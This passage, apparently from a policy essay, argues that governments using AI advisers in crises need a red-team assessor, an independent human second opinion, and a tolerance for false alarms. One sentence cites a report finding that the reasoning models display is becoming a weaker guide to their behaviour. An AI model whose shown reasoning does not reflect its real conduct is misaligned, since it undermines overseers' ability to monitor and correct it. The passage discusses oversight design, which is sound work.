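Somebody also has to judge the list from the rival's side. That assessor should see only what the rival can see: the measures, the public statements and whatever has passed through private channels. From these, the assessor could write the briefing that B's leaders are probably getting from their own advisers, including what they expect A to demand next. Senior officials dismissed the SIGMA games, in which Americans had played Hanoi's side, so an assessor needs the right to a written answer before the next step goes ahead.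 Even then, the assessor may misjudge a closed government whose members nobody in A knows well.

The third requirement is a second source of advice. If an adviser misses one dangerous step in five, and a second adviser is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes, both will miss only one dangerous step in 25. If the second adviser is a copy of the first, it will probably miss the same steps, and the government will become more confident while catching few additional dangers. If half of each adviser's misses come from material that both rely on, both will miss about one dangerous step in nine. A second AI system from another company may have learned from many of the same texts, so at least one source should be a group of people who know the rival and who write down their view before they see the AI's.

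The second source should also answer a different question. The first adviser explains why a measure is a good idea, and a second asked to check that reasoning will usually agree, because in this scenario the reasoning is sound. The second should instead say how the rival could back down after the measure, and what the rival would do if it couldn't. Reading the first adviser's own reasoning may not tell officials as much. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that what models show of their reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to their behaviour.

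These methods will produce false alarms, and Ball's forecast of war with China may have been one. How many a government should accept depends on how much harm the mistakes do. In the worked example, wrongly refusing the second measure loses 0.6, while stopping the fourth saves 5. On those figures, a review would still be worth having if it wrongly refused eight measures like the second for every dangerous one it stopped.
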